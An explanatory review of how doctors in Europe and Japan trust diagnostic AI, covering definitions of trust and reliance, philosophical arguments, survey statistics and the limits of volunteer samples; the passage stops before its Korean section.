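# Physician trust in medical AI in Europe, Japan and Korea

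## What does it mean for a doctor to trust a diagnostic AI?

Diagnostic AI is software that learns from data and proposes, ranks or makes a diagnosis. Some of it reads X-rays or photographs of the retina, some warns that a patient on a ward is about to deteriorate, and some suggests diagnoses in conversation. Since 2018, researchers have surveyed and interviewed doctors in Europe, Japan and Korea about whether they trust such software, and have run experiments to see what doctors do when it advises them. One common claim is that clinicians trust AI without any training in it, and another is that medicine is a field in which people distrust AI. Doctors who hesitate worry about accountability, meaning who is answerable for a decision and its outcome (legal liability is the part that courts enforce). They also worry about losing human input and about oversimplification, where an AI reduces a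 patient to the data it can process and misses context that matters to the diagnosis. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use the word "trust" for several different things.

### The tools doctors may have in mind

Most current and proposed AI systems in medicine take in an image, such as a scan, a photograph or a digitised slide, and return a finding. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sorts chest X-rays into normal and possibly abnormal. It writes the reports on the films it classes as normal, so that no radiologist needs to look at them, and passes the rest to a doctor. In a test on about 10,000 films from Finland, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal films (its sensitivity) and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones (its specificity), so it still sent nearly two-thirds of the normal films to a radiologist.

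Other image-reading tools only outline or grade a feature on an image that the doctor then reads. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) calls a tool autonomous if no physician reviews its conclusion, and assistive if the doctor interprets its output. A doctor who uses an autonomous tool depends on it for patients whose images she never sees.

Some decision-support systems combine data from patients' measurements and records. Starke and colleagues give the example of an intensive-care alarm that uses data from several monitors to warn of circulatory failure up to eight hours ahead. Strictly speaking, it forecasts a condition, whereas an image reader detects one. It predicted 90% of the episodes in its test data, but it interrupts doctors on a ward where false alarms already wear out the staff.

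Doctors usually decide for themselves when to use a chatbot built on a language model, a program that generates text. They tend to consult it when in doubt, as they would a colleague, whereas an image reader or an alarm offers an opinion on every case. The doctor types in a history and some test results, and the chatbot returns a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. Hanhart and Zohar note that generative tools are also entering clinical documentation, where they may omit or fabricate important details. If a questionnaire mentions only "AI in medicine", two doctors can give the same rating to quite different tools.

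### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is an attitude, a doctor's willingness to depend on an AI's output when an error could harm a patient. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the system and its makers, such as accuracy, openness and answerability, that would justify that trust. Either can exist without the other. *In AI We Trust* quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that deceivers can attract trust and that people can deny it to those who deserve it. In medicine, for example, hundreds of American hospitals ran a sepsis alarm that, Hanhart and Zohar report, missed 67% of septic patients when outside researchers tested it.

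Reliance is what a doctor does with AI advice, which can differ from how much the doctor claims to trust it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. Calibrated trust is high where the AI is usually right and low where it is often wrong, so more trust is not always better. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare* (Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury, 2020) points out that a clinician with maximum trust accepts every recommendation, including the wrong ones. It also mentions a skin-cancer model for which less than 5% of the training data came from dark-skinned patients. A doctor who knows this can rely on the model for some patients and be wary of it for those with dark skin.

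An invented case shows how the four terms differ. A radiologist uses an AI that reads chest X-rays, which its maker tested on upright films of adult outpatients. The maker has also published that the AI fails on films taken at the bedside with the patient lying down. The AI's accuracy on upright films and the maker's openness about bedside films are part of its trustworthiness, which doesn't depend on her opinion of it. Her trust is how willing she is to sign a report based on its output, knowing that a missed collapsed lung can kill. Her reliance is what she does with that output. On a busy night with forty films waiting, she accepts "no collapsed lung" on a bedside film that she had meant to read herself. Her trust is well calibrated, because she doubts the AI on such films, but her reliance that night is not, because she follows it anyway. If she had followed it even though the edge of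 the collapsed lung was plain on the screen, psychologists would call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Some philosophers think the radiologist's attitude should not be called trust. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that people can rely on an AI but cannot trust it. He begins with a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and plans his break-in around her habit. The burglar relies on her, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. A man in chronic pain who turns to his family doctor of fifteen years both relies on her and trusts her. Hatherley then looks for what the doctor's case has that the burglar's lacks.

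On one view, trust depends on the motives of the person being trusted. The political theorist Russell Hardin argues that I trust you only if I believe that you take my interests into account because they are mine. For the philosophers Annette Baier and Karen Jones, trust depends on the other person's goodwill. An AI has no motives, so on any of these accounts it isn't the kind of thing a doctor can trust. Hardin himself wrote that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", however heavily he came to rely on it.

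Hatherley also suggests that obligation separates trust from reliance. Relying on someone means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means believing they ought to do it. A doctor who accepts a patient's trust takes on a duty and deserves blame for neglecting it. When an AI misses a fatal disease, it makes no sense to blame the software, so people hold the designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician responsible. Hatherley made this argument about patients. He feared that if AI outperforms doctors, doctors will have to defer to it, leaving patients dependent on something that cannot care about them. Much of the argument also applies to a doctor who depends on AI to read images, since the software has no sense of duty to her either.

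Defenders of trust in medical AI mostly accept that software has no goodwill, but argue that trust doesn't always require it. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, whose account Hanhart and Zohar adopt, say that to trust a medical AI is to rely on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable. A doctor who compares every output with the scan relies on the tool, but trusts it only after they stop comparing. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a more demanding layer in the same model, "reflective trust", in which a person hands over a decision only after assessing how reliable the agent is at that task. *Intentional machines* (2022) argues instead that the system contains the intentions of the people who built it for a purpose, so a doctor can sensibly judge those intentions along with its reliability and competence.

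Mainz, in *Medical AI*, disputes Hatherley's premises. He argues that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents allows an AI to be trustworthy, and that trust does not by itself create moral obligations. He adds that even if Hatherley were right it would matter little, because people mostly care whether the AI is reliable. That last point seems right for a doctor deciding whether to act on a scan. It is less convincing once something has gone wrong, because even a highly reliable tool sometimes errs, and its reliability does not settle who should answer for the error. Hanhart and Zohar sensibly separate trust from reliance. They argue that doctors can trust developers, regulators and hospitals, with or without good reason, because these can make and break commitments. Doctors should rely on, rather than trust, the output for a particular patient, in proportion to how far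 they have been able to check it.

The dispute doesn't invalidate surveys of doctors. Willingness to depend on an output is a real attitude, and Hatherley could accept everything a survey finds about it and object only to calling it trust. But the philosophers expose a weakness in how researchers word the question. *Before and beyond trust* gives the usual form of a trust relationship as "A trusts B to x". A questionnaire that asks doctors whether they trust AI omits what they would trust it to do (the x), and often gives little detail about which AI is meant (the B).

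### How surveys turn trust into a number

Researchers do not agree on what trust in healthcare AI means. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and reported that only 35% defined trust explicitly, though its own count, 15 of the 40, comes to 37.5%. No two studies used the same definition. One defined trust as willingness to rely on a system out of confidence that it will behave as expected. Another treated accepting a computer's recommendation as the visible sign of trust, which makes trust nearly the same thing as reliance. Some of this variety is natural, because the review covers patients and the public as well as clinicians, and surgical robots as well as diagnostic software. Even so, if one study finds that 60% of respondents trust AI and another finds 40%, the two may have asked different questions.

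Surveys most often measure trust by asking for agreement with a single statement, such as "I trust AI to support my diagnoses", on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Longer scales average the answers to several statements. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements, each with seven possible answers, and people's answers to the four were closely correlated. One of the four reads "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", which attributes to the software the kind of motive that Hatherley says it lacks. Someone who shares his view could rate that statement low and the one about reliable support high, and their average would be a middling score that reflects neither opinion.

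Other questionnaires measure acceptance. Many derive from the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues published in 2003 to explain why employees take up new software. It predicts a person's intention to use a technology mainly from how much they expect it to improve their performance, how much effort they expect it to take, and whether people who matter to them think they should use it. Actual use depends on that intention and on "facilitating conditions" such as equipment and technical help. A questionnaire for Japanese doctors draws on this model. Trust is not among UTAUT's original factors, though researchers often add it. A doctor may intend to use a tool without trusting it, because the hospital has bought it and the department head likes it.

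Published results mostly come as one of three statistics.

- **A mean** is the average answer. If 60 of 100 doctors answer 3 and 40 answer 4, the mean is 3.4. If 60 answer 5 and 40 answer 1, the mean is also 3.4, although the first group is lukewarm and the second is split down the middle. A mean needs the spread of answers beside it.
- **Cohen's d** expresses the gap between two groups' means in units of that spread, the standard deviation. If radiologists average 3.6 and surgeons 3.2, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.5 the groups still overlap heavily: with bell-shaped distributions, the average radiologist would score above about 69% of the surgeons.
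- **An adjusted odds ratio** compares the odds of an answer in two groups after allowing for other differences between them. Suppose 60% of doctors with AI training say they trust AI, and 50% of those without. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, against 50 to 50, or 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5. (The trained doctors are only 1.2 times as likely to say so, and readers often confuse the two figures.) A ratio of 1 means no difference.

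Statistical adjustment matters because doctors' AI familiarity, formal AI training and clinical seniority tend to be related. AI familiarity is how well doctors say they know AI or how often they use it. Formal AI training is a course on AI in medicine. Clinical seniority is years in practice or professional rank, regardless of contact with AI. If younger doctors are both more familiar with AI and more trusting of it, a raw comparison cannot show whether youth or familiarity explains the trust, but a statistical model can compare doctors of similar age. The model cannot show that familiarity causes trust, since doctors who already like AI may seek it out. It also cannot correct for a convenience sample, whose respondents volunteered or were easy to reach and may not represent all doctors.

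### What a trust score leaves out

To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the doctor would have done alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each person decide, see the AI's advice, and decide again. They set aside cases where the first decision and the advice agree, because nobody can tell afterwards whose judgment the person followed. Two measures come from the disagreements:

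- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the doctor was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the doctor adopts the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the doctor was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the doctor keeps the right answer.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 60 cases, and the doctor switches to its answer in 45 of them, so relative AI reliance is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. The doctor is right in the other 40 and keeps the original answer in 20 of them, so relative self-reliance is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. This doctor, A in the table below, ends up with 65 correct answers, more than the 40 from working without the AI or the 60 from always accepting its answer. But the doctor also gives up half of the correct answers that the AI disagreed with. Doctors B and C face the same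 100 cases.

| Doctor | Switches when the AI is right (of 60) | Switches when the AI is wrong (of 40) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct at the end (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 20 | 75% | 50% | 65 |
| B | 55 | 10 | 92% | 75% | 85 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 50% | 12.5% | 35 |

All three doctors follow the AI in 65 of the 100 disagreements, and all three could honestly tick "agree" beside "I trust the AI". But B can tell good advice from bad, while C would have done better ignoring the AI. Neither a single trust score nor a count of how often each doctor switches would show this difference.

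Experiments support this, though mostly with lay people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice at the right times, and 20 of them used lay participants. When Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that led to the AI's answer raised relative AI reliance (how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one) from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Average trust scores hardly differed, at 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how much they relied on an AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

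The two reliance measures count only disagreements between the doctor and the AI, so they miss cases where both make the same mistake. Hanhart and Zohar argue that these mistakes are the most likely to go unnoticed, because agreement makes the doctor feel more certain and gives nobody a reason to look again.

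## How do doctors in Europe view AI diagnosis?

Most European doctors surveyed welcome AI as an assistant but oppose letting it decide alone. The strength of their support is harder to establish because it varies with who took part, when, and how researchers worded the questions. European researchers have mostly asked doctors about AI in general, and seldom whether they would rely on a particular tool's output, so the surveys cover curiosity, worry, expected benefits and willingness to use AI as much as trust.

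### German doctors before ChatGPT

*Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 498 doctors across Germany about AI, mainly as an aid to diagnosis. Its examples were software that finds patterns in X-rays and scans, and software that combines several kinds of data, such as genetic and laboratory results. Although the paper came out in August 2025, the doctors answered between February 2021 and January 2022, before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The survey therefore doesn't show what German doctors think of language models.

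Of the respondents, 89.8% saw AI as an aid for medical staff and 5.8% saw it as a sole decision maker. Most expected it to speed up routine tasks (83.1%) and to make diagnosis and treatment safer (74.9%). Heinrichs and colleagues combined seven items about openness, hope and expected benefits into an enthusiasm score from 1 to 5, and the median score was 4.

The study's second score, for scepticism and apprehension, is reversed, so a higher number means a less sceptical doctor. The median was 3.62. Before the reversal, average agreement with feeling "skeptical" was 2.64, a little below the neutral 3, and the average for feeling "anxious" was 1.97, which suggests that few of these doctors were frightened of AI, though a good many had doubts about it.

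None of the attitude questions mentioned trust. The closest was whether doctors would seek a second opinion from an AI when making a decision, and they were typically inclined to do so (average agreement 3.73). They also tended to agree that AI can effectively support physicians (4.37), but not that it is superior to a physician's clinical experience (2.47).

Three-quarters (75.7%) of the German doctors surveyed were concerned that they could not see how an AI reaches its decisions, and even more were worried about liability for errors. At least half the sample scored 4 or more for enthusiasm, so at least a quarter of all respondents were both enthusiastic about AI and concerned about its opacity.

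In December 2023 Heinrichs interviewed 13 other doctors, seven of whom did research on AI. Some wanted to follow the AI's reasoning before they trusted it, especially if its conclusion contradicted theirs. One radiologist thought this debate was futile. He said he didn't understand how an MRI scanner works either, yet he trusted its images. He was less hopeful about AI saving time, because he expected radiologists to read 60 CT scans where they used to read 50.

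Heinrichs and colleagues suggest that doctors' views had changed little since the survey. Thirteen conversations with people other than those surveyed, on partly different questions, are weak evidence for this. But their explanation is plausible: AI had hardly entered routine practice in German hospitals, so most doctors had little new experience to change their minds.

### Why doctors use AI, and why they don't

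An Italian survey suggests that doctors make little use of AI because many hospitals don't have any, not necessarily because they distrust it. Two papers report the results, *Augmenting, Not Replacing* (2025) and *How do doctors perceive AI in their medical practice?* by Sartori, Binelli and colleagues. Professional associations passed an online questionnaire to their members. More than 300 people began it, and both papers analyse the 193 completed questionnaires. The first paper dates the survey from January to July 2024 and the second from January to November, and neither explains the difference.

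Of the 193 respondents, 57 were medical physicists, who look after the technical side of scanning and radiation treatment, so at most 136 were doctors, 39 of them radiologists. The questionnaire began by defining AI as systems that learn from data and make predictions without human intervention. The definition does not mention generative AI, and a respondent could have read it as covering ChatGPT, although *Augmenting, Not Replacing* says it kept generative AI out of the answers.

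Respondents who used AI mostly did so to save time, get repeatable results faster and have an independent second opinion. Some also chose "I trust AI technology for its accuracy" as a reason. Medical physicists were more likely than other respondents to cite a reduction in slow or repetitive tasks as a reason (37% against 17%) and to think that professionals who use AI will replace those who don't (26% against 12%).

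Among those who did not use AI, the most common reason was that their workplace did not have it. Fewer chose "I do not trust a technology whose decisions I cannot understand". Only 12% of medical physicists cited lack of access, compared with 40% of the other specialists. The abstract of *Augmenting, Not Replacing* nevertheless lists trust among the major obstacles to adoption, which fits the answers about risk better than the reasons people gave for not using AI.

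Respondents doubted that AI could match an expert's know-how or handle unfamiliar data. They also thought that developers build these systems without understanding clinical practice, and that the results are hard to interpret. Other worries were that AI has no moral duty to patients and might damage their trust in their doctors.

Sartori and colleagues also asked what respondents do when an AI's result differs from what they expected. The great majority said they take the discrepancy seriously because humans and machines complement each other. *Augmenting, Not Replacing* presents these answers as evidence that doctors actively investigate conflicts and then decide whether to revise their opinion. The answer options weaken that conclusion. Two of the alternatives were to ignore the discrepancy because humans are superior, or because automated systems are always prone to faulty design, and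 few professionals would want to describe themselves that way. A third option was muddled, because it involved ignoring the discrepancy in the belief that the machine is superior. The answers show what doctors think a good doctor does, but not whether they do it on a busy day.

Respondents were less sure whether a medical report should include the AI's recommendation. Thirty-seven percent said yes, 23% said no, and 40% did not know.

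### Radiologists who now have the tools

Radiologists have had more contact with AI than most doctors, and the European Society of Radiology has surveyed its members about it several times. *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) compares 675 responses from 2018 with 572 from January to March 2024. In 2018, 20% of respondents used AI in clinical practice. By 2024, 48% did, and another 25% planned to.

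In the 2024 questionnaire, 421 respondents had used certified AI tools. Of these, 53% were satisfied or very satisfied with the tools, 34% were neutral and 12% were dissatisfied. These are among the few European figures based on experience with real products, since most others reflect expectations.

Those expectations had become slightly more pessimistic. The share who thought AI would create more jobs for radiologists fell from 32% to 20%, although about half still expected no change. Nearly half (47%) expected AI to increase their reporting workload, in line with the German radiologist's prediction about CT scans, while 32% expected it to fall.

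In 2024, 48% of respondents thought patients would not accept a report that an AI had written without a physician's supervision and approval, 16% thought they would, and the rest thought it was too early to tell. In 2018, 55% thought patients would not accept one. Part of the drop may come from a change in the sample. People who were neither radiologists nor radiologists in training made up about 1% of respondents in 2018 and 24% in 2024, largely because the 2024 survey included radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners.

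Zanardo and colleagues also asked about language models, which the German survey was too early to cover. About a quarter of respondents (26%) used them in their practice, and another 52% were interested in doing so. Most users wanted help with research, writing or reading the literature, and only 17 of the 151 users used a language model for screening or diagnosis. The most common worry, shared by 56% of respondents, was that the models would be unreliable or biased. Zanardo and colleagues point out that no product certified for medical use contained such a model at the time, so doctors who used one clinically did so without authorisation.

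### Doctors outside radiology

British surveys cover more specialties, and one found more guarded views. For *Healthcare ethics and artificial intelligence* (BMJ Open, 2024), Warrington and Holm surveyed UK doctors between 10 January and 1 March 2024. They recruited through social media groups for doctors, hospital organisations and the medical royal colleges, which are the specialties' professional bodies. The abstract gives 272 participants, but that figure counts every response, and 211 remained after the exclusion of people who did not consent, did not finish or were not UK-registered doctors. Only seven were radiologists, while 64 were foundation doctors, who are in their first two years after medical school.

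Most respondents (72%) disagreed that AI should make even simple decisions about patients without a doctor, and 17% agreed. When asked whether health services should introduce AI more quickly because its benefits outweigh the risks, 54% disagreed and 23% agreed. Almost all (98%) wanted a legal framework for AI in healthcare. The most common worry, shared by 87%, was about commercial companies using patients' data, and 66% were concerned that AI would be biased against some groups of patients.

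The questionnaire's wording probably inflates some of these numbers. Every item on worries began with "I am concerned", and people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. This tendency would also have led more respondents to agree that AI should decide alone, yet most disagreed. Their opposition to autonomous AI is therefore more convincing than the high levels of concern.

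These doctors may also have been thinking of AI tools other than diagnostic ones. Just over half (56%) had used an AI program. Of those who had used one for work, education or research, 37% had used it to write reflective pieces for their training portfolios and 37% for administrative tasks. Few had used it to interpret scans. A doctor who knows AI mainly as a chatbot that drafts essays may reasonably be wary of using AI in patient care, and may have no settled view of software that detects lung nodules.

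General practitioners (GPs) have taken up chatbots fairly quickly. *General practitioners adoption of generative artificial intelligence* reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 UK GPs, of whom 25% used generative AI in clinical practice. The figure a year earlier was 20%, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025). Of the GPs who used it, 27% (about 7% of all those surveyed) asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. More of them (35%) used it to write notes after appointments.

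Results were similar in the largest British sample, 2,108 GPs surveyed in the summer of 2025 by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners. The Nuffield Trust's *AI* reports that 28% used AI in their clinical practice. Like the German doctors, the 1,006 GPs surveyed in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* (2025) were both hopeful and worried. They expected AI to help with documentation, gathering information from patients and diagnosis, but feared legal trouble, harm to patients and wider health inequalities.

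Doctors in another British survey were less guarded about AI than those in Warrington and Holm's. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, ran the survey in 2023–24 with support from the General Medical Council, which registers doctors. More than a quarter of respondents had used AI in their practice in the previous 12 months, and most viewed it positively, according to the General Medical Council's *Understanding doctors' experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*. Many were still unsure about the risks and their professional responsibilities when using it.

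Family doctors elsewhere in Europe have drawn less attention. Akyon, Arman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Among Young Family Doctors in Europe*, surveyed 134 of them in 20 countries, fewer than seven per country on average. A standard questionnaire measured how prepared they felt to work with AI. It has 22 items, each scored from 1 to 5, so totals range from 22 to 110 with a midpoint of 66. The median score was 69. Feeling prepared is not the same as trusting AI, since a doctor could score high because she knows what is wrong with a tool. Still, these young doctors felt only moderately confident about working with AI, though one might expect them to be at ease with it.

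Family doctors in Lithuania interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities and Challenges of AI in Primary Healthcare* said that automating routine tasks could save them time. They were cautious about how reliable AI is and wanted a human to keep overseeing it.

### What experienced users say they want

In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 radiologists at two hospitals, in Amsterdam and Zurich, what would make them trust one AI tool and ignore another. All 18 had worked with AI, for example to detect clots in the lungs or assess strokes, and seven had helped to train, test or develop it. Eleven described their attitude as positive and five as mixed. Radiologists who spoke well of AI often went straight on to what it might do in the future, and those with mixed views tended to find today's AI overhyped or limited to specific tasks.

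All but one of the 18 participants named accuracy and reliability as a condition of trust, and all of them said that speed affected whether they would use a tool. One radiologist would not use even an accurate AI if it took ten minutes per scan, but three others would give up some time if patients benefited. Three said they could accept some false alarms if they could check them quickly and the tool caught things a human might miss. This applies to clots in the lungs, for example, because a false alarm takes only a moment to dismiss and a missed clot can kill.

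These answers help explain why European radiologists are only moderately satisfied. An accurate tool can still disappoint doctors if they have to open another program, wait for it to load and copy the result into a report. Survey questions about trust alone would miss this problem, since a radiologist may trust a tool's output but never have time to retrieve it.

Sixteen of the radiologists said that the institution that developed an AI tool affected their trust in it, and they generally preferred universities and hospitals to private companies. Ten were influenced by colleagues' opinions, and eleven wanted evidence such as large trials or peer-reviewed studies. Half wanted to know which patients' data the developers had used to train the system, which would help them judge how much to trust it.

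Half of the doctors raised transparency, though most accepted that they did not need the full technical detail and might not follow it. Several compared AI to a scanner, as the German radiologist had, but one drew nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that radiologists know enough about the physics of MRI to recognise when an image has gone wrong and ought to know at least that much about AI. The disagreement is about errors. If an AI were always right, as the German radiologist supposed, nobody would need to understand it, but AI makes mistakes, so doctors need some way to tell when to doubt it.

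Fifteen of the 18 interviewees wanted radiologists to keep control of the diagnosis. Seven worried that they or their colleagues would come to depend too heavily on AI, though they mostly spoke of this as a future danger. One expected the opposite, that wanting to catch AI's mistakes would keep radiologists alert. Chupetlovska and colleagues say heavy workloads make AI attractive but also leave doctors little time to check it. The interviews cannot show how well the 18 oversee AI in practice.

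### How far the surveys can be compared

European doctors agree most clearly that AI should not act alone. Only 5.8% of the German sample saw it as a sole decision maker, and only 17% of the British sample would let it make even simple decisions without a doctor. The two surveys asked quite different questions, one before ChatGPT's release and one after, and radiologists made up most of one sample but hardly any of the other. Their agreement is therefore unlikely to be due to how either survey was done. Respondents in several countries also expected AI to save time on routine work and worried about opaque or unreliable output.

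The surveyed doctors differed in how keen they were on AI. The German doctors had a median enthusiasm of 4 out of 5, while more than half of Warrington and Holm's respondents opposed a faster rollout. The surveys differ in too many other ways to show whether German doctors like AI more than British doctors do. Some of these differences appear in the table.

| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | Share who were radiologists | AI that the questions covered |
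|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrichs and colleagues, Germany | Feb 2021 – Jan 2022 | 498 | 61% | Mainly diagnostic aids |
| Sartori and colleagues, Italy | 2024 | 193 | 20%, plus 30% medical physicists | Systems that learn from data, generative AI excluded |
| Zanardo and colleagues, mostly Europe | Jan – Mar 2024 | 572 | 61%, plus 15% radiologists in training | AI in radiology, with separate questions on language models |
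| Warrington and Holm, UK | Jan – Mar 2024 | 211 | 3% | AI of any kind |

Radiologists make up most of two of these samples because radiology societies sent out the invitations. They probably think differently from other doctors, since they use AI more and mostly for one kind of task, so the results may not apply to other specialties. Heinrichs and colleagues found no difference in attitude between specialties, which is mildly reassuring. But their sample included only 33 surgeons and 33 specialists in internal medicine, too few to detect anything but a large difference, and these doctors may not be typical because they chose to answer a questionnaire about AI.

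The more serious problem is that doctors chose whether to take part. In the German sample, 95% said they were interested in AI and 20% did research on it, which cannot be true of German doctors as a whole. Doctors who knew AI better were also more enthusiastic, so a sample with too many of them will overstate enthusiasm. The 76% completion rate, which Heinrichs and colleagues take as a sign of strong interest in the subject, covers only people who had already agreed to take part. The 498 usable responses are 33% of the 1,492 people who opened the link, and nobody knows how many doctors saw the invitation and ignored it.

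About 28,000 members of a European radiology society received Zanardo and colleagues' survey by email, and 2% completed it. Zanardo and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents probably do not represent the society, but suggest that there is no widespread fear of AI among members, because fearful members would have used the survey to express it. However, the 98% who did not complete the survey may have been afraid, content or too busy, and their not responding isn't evidence for any of these.

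A larger sample of volunteers can still be unrepresentative. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption and the Future of the Primary Care Profession*, Blease, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed UK GPs again in January 2026, offering a £7.50 shopping voucher. Of the 9,392 GPs who logged in to the website that hosted the survey, 1,116 opened it and 1,004 finished, according to *Appendix 1. Checklist for Reporting Results of Internet E-Surveys (CHERRIES)*. A voucher may attract some GPs who have no interest in AI, whom an appeal to enthusiasts would miss, but about nine in ten did not open the survey. In July 2025, Esnaashari, Hashem and colleagues wrote in *Exploring doctors' perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems* that no study had yet explored the views of a representative sample of doctors, a gap they set out to fill in the UK. The volunteer surveys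 are good evidence of which hopes and worries European doctors have, but not of how many doctors share them.

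## How do doctors in Japan and Korea view AI diagnosis?

European researchers have mostly asked doctors about AI as an assistant. The main Japanese survey described an AI that diagnoses and treats patients without a doctor, and respondents still leaned slightly towards using it. Korean researchers have recently asked more about software doctors already have, and nearly half of the doctors in a large 2025 survey had used such software.

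### The same twenty questions in 2018 and 2025

Tamori, Yamashina and colleagues surveyed 399 doctors and 600 members of the public in Japan in November 2018 (*Acceptance of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 2022). Suzuki, Tamori and colleagues put the same 20 questions to 300 doctors and 300 members of the public in June 2025 (*Changes in the acceptance of artificial intelligence in medicine*, 2026). ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The surveys sampled different doctors, so comparing them can show whether opinion shifted across the profession, but not whether individual doctors changed their minds.

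The questions were adapted from UTAUT, a model of why people take up new software, to suit people who had never used medical AI. Respondents answered almost all of them on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "cannot say either way". None of the questions mentioned trust. The closest were about whether AI would deliver accurate diagnoses and whether respondents would be willing to use "AI-driven medicine". The table gives the doctors' average answers to half of the questions.

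| Question to doctors | 2018 | 2025 | Change (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should legislation regulate AI in medicine? | 4.01 | 4.07 | 0.07 |
| Are you concerned about who would be accountable for an accident? | 3.91 | 3.83 | −0.08 |
| Will AI be essential in medicine? | 3.74 | 3.81 | 0.08 |
| Will AI in medicine be useful? | 3.72 | 3.77 | 0.05 |
| Could doctors work more efficiently with AI? | 3.44 | 3.62 | 0.21 |
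| Would you be willing to use AI-driven medicine? | 3.43 | 3.54 | 0.11 |
| Are you concerned about leaks of personal data? | 3.38 | 3.36 | −0.02 |
| Will AI deliver accurate diagnoses? | 3.11 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Could doctors easily operate it? | 2.97 | 3.01 | 0.04 |
| Do you know much about AI in medicine? | 2.66 | 2.73 | 0.07 |

The averages changed little over seven years of rapid progress in AI. Willingness to use AI rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval for d, −0.04 to 0.26). The data are compatible with no change or a modest rise, but not with a large one.

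Expected efficiency was the only one of the 20 answers to change significantly. Chance alone would produce about one result past the usual 5% threshold in 20 comparisons, although this one was well past it (p = 0.005). The later sample's older age is a better explanation than chance. Doctors aged 65 or over made up 9.5% of the sample in 2018 and 25.3% in 2025, and once Suzuki and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the difference between the years was no longer significant (p = 0.415). This suggests that older doctors expected more efficiency from AI than younger ones did.

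The doctors were lukewarm about the accuracy of AI diagnosis. Their ratings averaged 3.12 with a standard deviation of only 0.85, so most must have chosen the middle of the scale or a point next to it, rather than splitting into believers and sceptics. The typical respondent therefore thought AI would be useful but was not confident that its diagnoses would be right.

A high accountability score in the table means more concern, and doctors were about as concerned in 2025 as in 2018. Suzuki and colleagues write that they reversed some questions, including the one on data leaks, so that a higher score always meant greater acceptance. If that applied to the published averages, 3.91 would mean that doctors worried little about accountability. But in the 2018 results, 73.5% of doctors and public together said they were concerned, and the average for that whole sample was 3.92. Tamori and colleagues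 reversed the questions about worries only when they added all 20 answers into a total.

Both surveys used convenience samples recruited through Rakuten Insight, a company whose panel members sign up to answer questionnaires. Respondents identified themselves as doctors, and nobody checked. This method still has an advantage over an email from a radiology society, because it reaches doctors in any specialty, and they did not join the panel out of interest in AI. But the 2018 questionnaire was titled "Survey on AI in medicine", which Tamori and colleagues acknowledge may have attracted people who already cared about the subject.

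### An AI that needs no doctor

Both questionnaires defined AI in medicine as AI that determines diagnosis and treatment without requiring a doctor. Very little such software existed in 2018. Tamori and colleagues mention IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised that April to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. It screens for one disease and does not choose a treatment. The Japanese doctors were rating AI with a far broader role, and Japan's health ministry held that a doctor must always make the final decision.

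Because of this definition, the Japanese results can't be compared directly with those from Germany, where Heinrichs and colleagues asked mainly about diagnostic aids. A doctor might welcome an AI that checks her reading of a scan but never want one to treat a patient alone. She could consistently answer 5 to a German question about whether AI can support physicians and 1 to the Japanese question about willingness to use AI-driven medicine. Even if every doctor in both countries shared her views, the surveys would make German doctors look enthusiastic about AI and Japanese doctors look hostile to it.

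The ranking also depends on which German answer is used. A Japanese average of 3.54 looks low next to the German median of 4 for enthusiasm. But the Japanese look much keener on another comparison, because only 5.8% of the Germans saw AI as a sole decision maker, while at least half of the Japanese doctors in 2018 said they would be willing to use AI-driven medicine (their median answer was 4).

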